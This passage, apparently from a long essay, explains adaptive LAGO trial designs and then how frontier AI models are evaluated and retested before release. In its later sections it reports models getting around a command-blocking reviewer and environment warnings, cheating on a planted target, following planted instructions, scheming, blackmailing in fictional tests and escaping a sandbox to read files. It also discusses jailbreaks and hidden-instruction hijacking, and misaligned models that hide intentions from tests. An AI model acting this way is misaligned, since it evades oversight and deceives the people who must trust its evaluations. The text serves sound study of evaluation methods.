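Enrolling more patients makes a weak effect easier to detect but does not make it stronger. BetterBirth, a trial covering almost 160,000 mothers and newborns in Uttar Pradesh, India, tested whether coaching birth attendants to use the World Health Organization's Safe Childbirth Checklist would save lives. The attendants followed the recommended practices more often, but the trial found no significant reduction in its primary outcome, which combined stillbirths, early newborn deaths, maternal deaths and severe complications. The coaching programme could not be changed during the trial. *Optimizing Complex Health Intervention Packages through the Learn-As-you-GO (LAGO) Design* (Spiegelman, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a member of the trial's monitoring committee recalled how heartbreaking it was to watch the trial fail without being able to do anything.

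Lisa Hirschhorn, a BetterBirth investigator, suggested to Donna Spiegelman that such trials needed a way to improve the treatment while they ran, which led to the Learn-As-you-GO (LAGO) design. It is meant for packages with several adjustable components, such as the number of coaching visits and the length of an opening workshop. After each stage, the investigators estimate how much each component contributes, calculate a better package and introduce it in new centres. Other adaptive designs can drop a treatment or change how many patients receive it, but they use only versions that existed at the start.

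The original design had a goal for the outcome but none for power. Bing, Spiegelman and Lok (2025) added a power goal in *Learn-As-you-GO (LAGO) Trials* and tested it in simulations. The table lists what investigators must fix before such a trial, with the values from the main simulation.

| Fixed in advance | Main simulation |
|---|---|
| Number of stages | 2 |
| Centres per stage, each taking part in only one stage | 4 |
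| Participants per centre | 40, 50, 60 or 100 |
| Components and their permitted ranges | *x*₁ from 0 to 2, *x*₂ from 0 to 8 |
| Cost function *C*(*x*) | A cubic function, with costs that rise steeply at high doses |
| Outcome goal | Success in at least 70% of participants |
| Power goal | 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% |
| Final test | Comparison of success rates in all intervention and all control participants, at the 5% level |

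The investigators learn the components' effects during the trial and use them to choose the later versions of the package. For outcomes that are either a success or a failure, they use a logistic model, in which each additional unit of a component changes the logarithm of the odds of success by a constant amount. To separate the components' effects, they need centres that have used different combinations. In the simulation's first stage, one centre used neither component, one used only *x*₁, one used only *x*₂ and one used both.

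Spiegelman and colleagues report that two or three stages are the practical limit so far. They also say the number of stages can vary with resources, or the trial can end once the recommended package stops changing. The second option needs care because the recommendation depends on the results, so the number of stages would too.

### Calculating the next version

After the first stage, the investigators look for the package *x* with the lowest cost *C*(*x*) for which the predicted success rate reaches the outcome goal and the predicted power of the final test reaches the power goal. If the budget is fixed, they can instead look for the package within budget that gives the final test the highest power. At the end of the trial, they estimate the best package again from all the data, this time without the power goal because no further test remains.

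Bing and colleagues offer two ways of predicting power. Unconditional power is the probability that the trial would succeed if the investigators had chosen both packages before it began, allowing for chance in both stages. Conditional power is the probability of success given the first-stage results, so it allows for chance only in the second stage.

The halfway results from the previous example show the difference. Suppose the new treatment is now an adjustable package, the second stage again has 150 patients per group, and 67 in 150 still recover on the standard treatment. For 80% power, the second package needs a recovery rate of about 61% under the unconditional version and 59% under the conditional one, compared with 51% for the first package. The unconditional version is more cautious, and the package recommended under it is usually stronger and more expensive.

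The unconditional calculation has five steps.

1. Find the value that the square of the final *z* must exceed for significance. At the 5% level this is 1.96², or 3.84.
2. Find the non-centrality parameter that gives the required power. Here it is roughly the square of the *z* that the trial would produce on average, and for 80% power it must be at least 7.85, the same number as in the formula for the sample size.
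3. Work out the success rate that the next package needs for the whole trial to reach this value. In the example it is 61%.
4. Work out the highest success rate that the model predicts for any permitted package.
5. If that maximum is high enough for both goals, choose the cheapest package that meets them. If it meets the outcome goal but not the power goal, choose the strongest permitted package and accept the lower power. If it does not even meet the outcome goal, use a "shrinking" rule.

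The shrinking rule keeps a component at its first-stage dose if its estimated effect is less than half of what the outcome goal would require at the maximum dose. Above that point, the dose rises in proportion to the estimated effect until it reaches the maximum. Without the rule, a tiny change in the estimates could cause a large jump in the package, which would undermine the proofs behind the final analysis.

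The conditional version changes only how the investigators work out the required success rate. They set it so that the expected final difference exceeds the threshold for significance by 0.84 standard deviations of the remaining chance variation. (The theorem as printed has the variance in place of the standard deviation, which appears to be a slip.)

### How often simulated trials reach their power goal

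Bing and colleagues simulated 2,000 trials for each combination of sample size and goals. The table shows the percentage of trials that ended with a significant result. Where there are two figures, the first is for the conditional version and the second for the unconditional one.

| Participants per centre | Outcome goal only | With 80% power goal | With 90% power goal | With 95% power goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
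| 40 | 68.8 | 81.2 / 83.2 | 83.9 / 85.6 | 85.5 / 87.8 |
| 50 | 79.3 | 87.4 / 88.7 | 89.5 / 91.3 | 90.8 / 92.8 |
| 60 | 87.5 | 92.5 / 93.2 | 93.7 / 95.1 | 94.9 / 96.4 |

With 40 participants per centre, a power goal of 80% raises the power from 68.8% to just over 80%, but the power still falls short of goals of 90% and 95%. Bing and colleagues attribute the shortfall to imprecise estimates from a small first stage and to the permitted ranges, which limit how strong the package can become. With 100 participants per centre, the outcome goal alone gives a power of 98%, and a power goal adds almost nothing.

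The outcome goal also contributed to the success at 80%. In another set of simulations without one, 40 participants per centre gave a power of only 72.4% with the conditional version and 77.4% with the unconditional one. A trial that kept its first-stage packages throughout had a power of 59.2%. A likely reason both versions fell short of 80% is that the calculation selects the cheapest sufficient package. When chance makes the components look better than they are, the selected package is too weak. An outcome goal reduces this risk by setting a minimum strength. Bing and colleagues recommend the unconditional version to investigators who are unsure whether their samples are large enough.

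The trial also gives only a rough estimate of the best package. In simulations with 40 participants per centre and an 80% power goal, the final recommended package was meant to achieve a success rate of 70%, but its true rate ranged from about 60% to 79% in the middle 95% of trials.

All these figures hold only if participants in the same centre are independent once the package is taken into account. If ρ were 0.05, a centre of 40 would have a design effect of 2.95, and the power would be much lower. Bing and colleagues leave such centre effects to future research.

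### BetterBirth with a power goal

Bing and colleagues also asked what LAGO might have done for BetterBirth. They used neonatal apnoea, a temporary stop in a newborn's breathing, rather than the trial's primary outcome, and had data on it for 2,628 births. Apnoea occurred in 14.8% of births in the control group and 12.3% in the intervention group. The difference had a P value of 0.154 in the third stage alone and 0.064 in all three stages together.

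The first stage had only 72 births, so the researchers combined it with the second and calculated a new package for the third. They allowed 1 to 40 coaching visits and an opening workshop (the launch) of 1 to 5 days, and aimed to reduce apnoea to 10%. The estimates suggested that every five visits lowered the odds of apnoea by 11% and that each extra launch day raised them by 14%, though neither effect was significant. The calculated launch was therefore one day in every case.

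| Goals | Coaching visits | Simulated power |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal only | 21.2 | 72.6% |
| With 80% power goal, conditional | 26.7 | 88.6% |
| With 80% power goal, unconditional | 29.8 | 94.0% |
| With 90% power goal, conditional | 30.8 | 95.0% |
| With 90% power goal, unconditional | 36.4 | 98.5% |

For a real trial of this size, Bing and colleagues would choose the conditional version with an 80% goal, which means 27 visits and a one-day launch, at $5,544 per centre.

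This is weak evidence that LAGO would have rescued BetterBirth. The simulations assume that the effects estimated from all three stages are the true ones, but the 95% confidence interval for coaching runs from a 25% reduction in the odds of apnoea to a 6% increase. Coaching may therefore have no effect on apnoea, in which case 27 visits would not help. About two thirds of the births also came from the first two stages, which compared the same facilities before and after the programme began, so any other change over that time could look like an effect of coaching.

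The recommended package also depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Spiegelman and colleagues applied LAGO to the same trial, but with the goal that attendants carry out at least 80% of the essential birth practices observed. Each launch day then appeared to help a great deal, and the cheapest sufficient package had a four-day launch and 36 visits, at a cost of about $16,250. Investigators who had not fixed the outcome in advance could have justified either package. Several trials in the United States and sub-Saharan Africa are now using LAGO, and they should provide evidence from trials that planned for it from the start.

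### What a significant final result means

LAGO's final test combines data from different versions of the treatment package, some of which the investigators chose because of earlier results. The test can still keep its 5% error level because its null hypothesis is that no version of the package has any effect, however the centres carry it out. If that is true, a patient's chance of recovery is the same under every version. Changing versions then cannot alter the outcomes, and the final comparison behaves exactly as it would in a trial that never changed the package.

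Adapting the sample size lacks this protection if the trial is analysed naively, because a stage's size affects its weight in the final test even if the drug is useless. LAGO is safe in this respect only if the investigators fix the stages and their sizes in advance, or at least do not let them depend on the results. The exception is stopping for futility, which can depend on the results because it cannot produce a false success.

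The argument also requires that the test would be valid without adaptation. A simple comparison of success rates is not valid if patients in the same centre resemble one another. With 40 patients per centre and a correlation of 0.05, this comparison would show an effect of a useless package about 25% of the time instead of 5%, whether or not the package changed. Investigators who randomise centres therefore need a final test and a power calculation that both allow for clustering.

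Estimating each component's effect is harder, because the second-stage packages depend on the first-stage outcomes, so the two stages are no longer independent. Nevo, Lok and Spiegelman (2019), in *Analysis of "Learn-As-You-Go" (LAGO) Studies*, proved that the usual estimates are still valid in large samples. They assumed that earlier results influence later ones only through the recommended package, and that this recommendation settles on a fixed package as the first stage grows. The trial then increasingly resembles one with packages fixed in advance. Bing, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Learn-As-you-GO (LAGO) Trials*, extended the result to measured outcomes with a different proof, which assumes that the package shifts the average outcome without changing the random variation around it.

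Even when all these conditions hold, a significant result does not show that the last version works. Suppose that 96 of 150 patients recover with the first version and 66 of 150 in the control group, and that with the second version 66 of 150 recover in both groups. The combined recovery rates are 54% and 44%, and P is 0.014. The test has correctly rejected the claim that no version works, but the version the investigators would now recommend did no better than the control. If these were the true recovery rates, about 70% of such trials would end with a significant result. The 5% limit does not apply to the claim that the last version works. Similarly, a good record over several rounds of retraining does not show that the final AI model is safe.

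LAGO produces an estimate and a confidence interval for the recommended package, but both rely on the model. The package may even be one that nobody has tried. BetterBirth's launches lasted two or three days, so the prediction for a four-day launch is an extrapolation.

Investigators can test the last version directly by comparing it with a control group in the last stage alone. That comparison is fair if they chose the version from earlier data and randomised new centres, but it uses fewer patients. In the Multiphase Optimization Strategy (MOST), an older design, investigators first find a good package in an experiment, then test it unchanged in a new trial and leave the earlier data out of the final analysis. They lose some power, but a significant result is then evidence about the package they intend to use.

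## How frontier models are tested and retested before release

Investigators who use MOST stop improving a treatment before they test it, but developers of frontier models improve and test at the same time. The public learns how they do this mainly from system cards, which are released with the finished model, whereas investigators write a trial protocol before the first patient enrolls.

### From snapshot to release

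Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly. The developers also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for testing, because testers can learn little about what a model knows about viruses if it refuses to discuss them.

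Anthropic generally tests several snapshots of a model for dangerous capabilities during training. It then sets the model's risk level based on the release candidate's results and the trend across the earlier snapshots. It uses automated tests, red teaming (in which people try to get dangerous help out of the model), and uplift trials (which measure how much the model improves people's performance on a task). If a model does not advance the state of the art, the company may skip the most laborious of these.

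Some of the published results come from a different version of the model than the one released. In its summary of catastrophic risks, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But according to its detailed account of the biological tests, the red teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which also produced several of the automated scores. Anthropic calls this snapshot representative, but suspects that some of the weaknesses the red teamers found are more pronounced in it, which the company says modestly lowers its confidence. The difference between versions matters because those weaknesses were a main reason for judging the model less dangerous.

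OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes an additional check within the company. Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This puts it at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards even when only employees use the model. Before employees may use a version of Astra, it therefore undergoes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether it stays within the limits set for it. Use is then restricted for a period before the model becomes more widely available within the company as a coding agent.

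OpenAI also tried to predict how Astra would behave in ordinary use. It simulated more than 54,000 tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and labelled any misbehaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, because its employees give the model different work than the public does.

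Google may carry an assessment over from one model to another. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google evaluated Gemini 3 Pro for the most severe risks and found that it reached none of the critical capability levels. Google relied on that result for Flash, which is less capable. This saves a round of testing, but it assumes that a less capable model is no more dangerous in any area that matters.

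### The use of test results in training

Developers usually try to correct the faults they find, so they use the same test both to find faults and to check corrections. OpenAI has internal and external testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. After correcting the weaknesses they find, it repeats the old attacks and runs new rounds of automated ones. Repeating an old attack shows whether a known fault has returned, but only new attacks can show whether the correction works more generally.

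OpenAI therefore keeps some attacks out of training. In its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, half of the prompts come from an attacker model that the company did not use to generate training data. It also uses held-out attackers in longer conversations, where the attacker adjusts its strategy to the model's answers. The model passes those tests only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of *n* attempts. A model that resists 99% of attacks would resist 100 independent attacks in a row only 37% of the time.

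Some of the tests did not exist until training had finished, so they cannot have influenced it. One tested how models respond to Auto-review, a second model in Codex that can block risky commands. OpenAI started each run just after Auto-review had refused a command and watched what the model did next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test with warnings from the working environment, such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

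OpenAI ran another test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which difficult problems from a hacking benchmark were central. It took the hardest of these problems and planted a second target in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a model could cheat. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on such traps, although it had penalised cheating in other tasks. It warns that the result covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges and does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

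A benchmark kept out of training can still exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next if its prompts were chosen because the older model failed on them. OpenAI built its main benchmarks for harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a benchmark made up only of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, and that earlier models are expected to score low on jailbreaks designed to defeat them.

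A similar problem may affect a test in which the model finds a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. OpenAI says it repeatedly revised this test to elicit unwanted behaviour, but does not say which model it used for the revisions. If the testers revised the scenario until Sol misbehaved, some of the difference between the models may be due to the revisions.

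Google, too, reports its test results to the team building the model, but describes them as "high-level findings". A team told only that the model gives poor answers about self-harm can work on the general problem. If it also receives the failed prompts, it can train the model on them and pass the next round without solving that problem.

### The dispute over Claude 4

In 2025, the system card for Claude 4 led to a public argument about whether repeated testing before release could catch a misaligned model, one whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. A critic argued that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. The stopping rule was apparently to continue until enough tests passed. Any model released this way would pass most of the tests, whether or not it was safe.

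The critic described two kinds of unsafe model that could pass. One recognises that it is being tested and hides its intentions. The other has learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover. Even without deception or training on the tests, the released snapshot might be the first to pass by chance, with the same faults as the earlier ones that failed.

The critic gave the example of Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against releasing it. Apollo did not test the final version. Anthropic believed the final version would have done better, but the critic pointed out that Anthropic had kept changing the model until it looked better on the company's own tests. The critic wanted release to depend on outside tests of the final snapshot and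 on a set of held-out tests that Anthropic would run only once.

A co-author of the alignment assessment replied that this described most of the work poorly. The team had mainly searched for inputs that made the model behave badly, rather than using fixed sets of questions, and had not iterated very hard against the assessment. It had recorded some problems without a targeted attempt to fix them, such as the model resorting to blackmail in certain fictional scenarios. The team did not understand why the model did this, and it considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a fix. The co-author accepted the critic's description for more mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

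The co-author also conceded that an adaptive search does not remove the difficulty. A team could keep changing the model until its best red teamers found nothing wrong, but it would then know only that these red teamers had failed to find a problem. The assessment was not meant as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For Claude Opus 4, a safety case would have relied mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

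Another co-author said the actual rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. The team gave more weight to tests that had not influenced training, but it did not strictly separate training from testing or deliberately hold back any evaluation until the end. This co-author thought the separation had been sufficient. Early snapshots of the model also offered some reassurance, since a deceptive model would probably have shown its deception at some point during development.

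These replies partly answer the criticism. A broad search by people looking for faults is harder to pass than a fixed list of questions, and a team that leaves a fault uncorrected has not trained the model to hide it. But "severe enough to delay the launch" is still a stopping rule, and the team applies it after seeing the results. It also makes the safety standard depend on the cost of delay, which tends to rise as the launch approaches.

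The critic acknowledged a problem with their own proposal. If a candidate fails the held-out tests, the developer will presumably try to fix it, using the failure to guide development. The developer can limit this by using the held-out tests rarely, but can avoid it entirely only by ending the project after a failure.

### Thresholds and the judgements around them

Developers set thresholds before they test a model, but most are capability thresholds, which determine what safeguards the model needs. Crossing one is not a failure. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, and the company released it with stronger protections. An acceptance threshold would instead specify how well those protections must work or how often the model may misbehave.

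Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons. No single test measures either ability, so Anthropic also sets numerical cut-offs on particular tests. It has another cut-off for CoBench, an internal test in which the model diagnoses problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved.

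| Test | Cut-off | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| CoBench | At least 85% expected of a model that could replace research staff | Below the cut-off |

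The first three cut-offs indicate when a result is notable or concerning, but do not determine whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic already treated earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the score of 0.81 on a virology task had no practical consequence. For CB-2, it considers automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and relies heavily on experts' opinions. The biologists gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The scale existed beforehand, but Anthropic does not say what median would have put the model over the threshold.

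A developer can also discount a result after seeing it. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with a higher tier of risk on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but the company knew before the test that the targets were simulated, so it could have specified in a plan how much a high score would count.

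Anthropic's interpretation does not always make the model look safer. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, which would suggest that it is less useful for research. But Anthropic's staff found the new model somewhat more useful, so the company thought the gap might be an artefact and rated the model as more capable than its score implied.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next system card, describes such decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes". The numbers rise a little with each model, and the company then decides whether the new one has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions and agrees that Mythos 5.2 remains below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. Without such a number, a series of small increases could take a model past the danger point with no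 single release appearing to do so.

The disagreement is sharper over research automation. Anthropic's policy refers to "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling of its own pace that it could attribute to AI, and found none. Many of its indicators are confidential, and it acknowledges that they would be slow to register a recent change. In November, Mowshowitz objected to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If METR was measuring the same thing, its estimate is too close to 2 to say confidently whether the pace had doubled. A numerical threshold is of little use unless the developer also specifies how to measure the change and how to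 treat uncertainty in the measurement.

Developers can also stop relying on tests when models become too good at them. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic stopped giving these tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It relied more on the experience of its own staff, who had used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. This evidence is relevant, but outsiders cannot reproduce it, and it has no obvious cut-off.

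Even a test that stays in use may change. Anthropic updated the virology questions with images to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and both models score far above the experts' average. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the version used would have determined which model crossed it.

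Acceptance thresholds are harder to find in these documents. Google reports that Gemini 3 Flash met launch thresholds for child safety that expert teams had developed. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for the underlying model and to alignment tests that can block internal use, but gives no pass mark where it describes them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, noting that safety instructions on its own website improved the answers.

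Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a maximum number of rounds in its account of this process. Anthropic refers to "multiple model snapshots" and OpenAI to "new rounds" of automated attacks. Both companies give sample sizes for some results. Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 attacks to test whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack Astra, and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Such figures show how much data the testers collected, but not whether the testers had planned that amount or what power it was meant to give.

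The people who decide on a release also differ from those who oversee a trial. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. In a drug trial, the sponsor also decides, but the team running the trial does not see the interim results. An AI developer can hardly withhold results from its team during training, because the people who correct the model need to know what is wrong with it. It could withhold the results of a final set of held-out tests.

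### The time given to outside testers

Most testing takes place inside the company developing the model. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and described its work as a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. Its main evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran three tests of its own. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that it would still speed up researchers noticeably.

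METR said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its conclusion agreed with the company's, but the two were only partly independent because both drew on the same internal results. METR also could not be sure that its tests were new to the model. Mythos 5.1 did especially well at an exercise in training a small language model quickly, and METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised the model's training for similar tasks.

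Outside testers can still find things a developer has missed. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A tester with only a few days may have to concentrate on planned measurements and have little time to investigate unexpected events like this.

Frequent releases limit the time available for testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1. At that pace, an outside team that spent four weeks on each version would spend two fifths of the year testing one company's models. If it tested an early snapshot to save time, its results might no longer apply to the released model, as with Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.

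### Requirements in laws and company policies

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the Code calls for developers to define tiers of risk in advance and to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. They also have to describe "trigger points", such as stages of training or amounts of computing power, at which they will run lighter evaluations. These points resemble the scheduled interim analyses in a clinical trial. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations.

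A well-known outside tester may have much less time than the Code treats as normally adequate. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half the Code's example figure. This does not show that Anthropic departed from the Code, because the appropriate time depends on the risk and the method.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but they can decide how specific it is. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Neither the Code nor the Californian law sets a minimum number of test items or limits how many times a developer can retest a model.

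Most of the detail on how frontier models are tested comes from companies' own frameworks, which they can revise. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists a first version from May 2024 and new ones in February and September 2025. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) followed in April 2026 and is built mainly on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. Revisions are reasonable while knowledge of the risks is changing quickly, but a threshold binds a developer only if the version in force when testing began also applies to the release decision.

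In 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. The thresholds remain, but Anthropic may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed one if the necessary protections are already in place. The company now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models, and each system card explains how the new model changes the latest report.

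An overall judgement can include evidence that no planned test would have produced. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A rule based only on test scores might not have counted those incidents. However, outsiders cannot easily tell what further evidence would lead Anthropic to raise the assessment again, or whether it would then withhold a model.

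### Stating which results would change the conclusion

STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, addresses this problem in tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain how their test results support their conclusion about a model, what results would have overturned that conclusion, and whether they registered these conditions before testing. If a developer concludes that a model is not dangerous, readers can then see whether any plausible score would have led to the opposite conclusion. Because STREAM is a standard for reports, a developer can satisfy much of it by disclosing that it registered nothing.

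Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the standard to compare three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. Each contained useful information that the others lacked, so the developers could improve their reports by copying one another. All three were weaker on examples of test items and on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or inadequate testing.

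Among the 2026 results, the 85% cut-off on CoBench comes closest to a stated condition of this kind. Anthropic published it in its August risk report, before the system card for Mythos 5.1 appeared. A score below 85% is evidence that the model cannot replace the company's researchers, but Anthropic has not said that it would conclude from a score above 85% that the model can.

Developers also need to record changes made after publication. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the Astra card. Six days after publication, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and removed a chart comparing metrics, to reduce confusion. Later that month it corrected health scores affected by a wrongly configured test and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. The log shows that these changes came after the release. A similar log begun before the first round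 would also show how the tests and thresholds changed while the developer was still deciding whether to release the model.

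## What a pass means after several rounds

A log of a developer's testing rounds shows how many failures came before the final pass. How much that pass is worth also depends on what the developer did after each failure. It might have discarded the candidate and trained a new one, retested a closely related model, or adjusted the same model until it passed.

### Replacing a failed candidate

In 2025, an alignment researcher published a thought experiment in which a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of the candidates they produce are aligned. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned candidates and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass too. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

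Suppose the developer runs the test only when training is over. It throws away any candidate that fails, trains a new one with another random idea from the list, and continues until one passes. This takes between five and six rounds on average. The candidate that passes is aligned with probability 50%, whether it was the first or the fiftieth, because the earlier failures were failures of other models. In general, if a proportion *π* of candidates are aligned, and the test passes aligned candidates with probability *s* and misaligned ones with probability *f*, a candidate that passes is aligned with probability

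*πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

The number of rounds does not appear in the formula. Each extra round gives an aligned candidate another chance to pass as well as a misaligned one, and with these numbers the two chances are equal. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that ten useless drugs have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success, because that calculation assumed that every drug was useless.

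### Adjusting a failed candidate

In the thought experiment, a small change to the weights (the numbers that training sets) of any misaligned model that fails the test would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. If the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, training will probably produce that change. All the candidates would then pass, but only 10% would be aligned, the same share as without the test. The researcher thought this outcome likely but could not prove it, because nobody knows exactly how the penalty would alter training.

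The researcher compared this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster with the sentence and the offer, then waits round the corner, so a passer-by can look up the translation before reaching the donor. Both donors hear a correct answer, but only the one who stopped strangers has good reason to think that the winner speaks French.

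A developer may also test first and adjust only the candidates that fail. Of 1,000 candidates, 820 fail, and 10 of those are aligned. If the adjustments do nothing except get the models past the test, a model that passes after adjustment has a 1.2% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% for one that passes without it. The average over all releases is 10%, but a reader who knows whether a model was adjusted can estimate its chance of being aligned much more accurately.

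Real adjustments often repair the fault. With these numbers, a model that passes after an adjustment is as likely to be aligned as one that passes in the first round if about half of the adjustments turn a misaligned model into an aligned one. Repeating the same test cannot show how often that happens. A new and unrelated test with the same error rates would help, but only to a limited extent. If the adjustments had repaired nothing, a model that also passed the new test would have a 10% probability of being aligned, up from 1.2% without that test.

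SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a real failure, adjustment and retest. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests models for biological risks, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with the evasion, and a user could later apply the same method to the dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported this on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests with the filters still off.

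The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so only one layer of protection had failed. OpenAI may have restored the model's general tendency to refuse such work, or it may have taught the model to refuse requests that look like this benchmark. The rise in the refusal rate from 2.1% to 100% fits both explanations. SecureBio's assessment also included a second refusal benchmark and questioning by its own virologists, and a similar improvement there would favour the first explanation.

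### What a limit on rounds changes

If the developer replaces each failed candidate with an independent one, it releases a model within *n* rounds with probability 1 − 0.82^*n*. Half of the released models are misaligned.

| Maximum number of rounds | No release | Aligned model released | Misaligned model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 67% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 37% | 31% | 31% |
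| 10 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A limit on rounds reduces the danger only by making a release less likely. It doesn't make a model that passes any more likely to be aligned, and it blocks aligned models as often as misaligned ones. The limit also has to cover all projects and developers together. Otherwise, a developer limited to five rounds could fail all five, start another project under a new name, and get five more. Even if ten developers ran only one round each, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of them released a misaligned model.

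A more accurate test helps more. Suppose the test passed only 1% of misaligned candidates and still passed 90% of aligned ones. With no limit on rounds, the developer would release an aligned model 91% of the time and a misaligned one 9% of the time. That 9% is the same as with one round of the original test. Requiring candidates to pass two tests like the original would work almost as well if the tests' errors were independent, since a misaligned candidate would pass both only 1% of the time.

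### The number of failures as evidence

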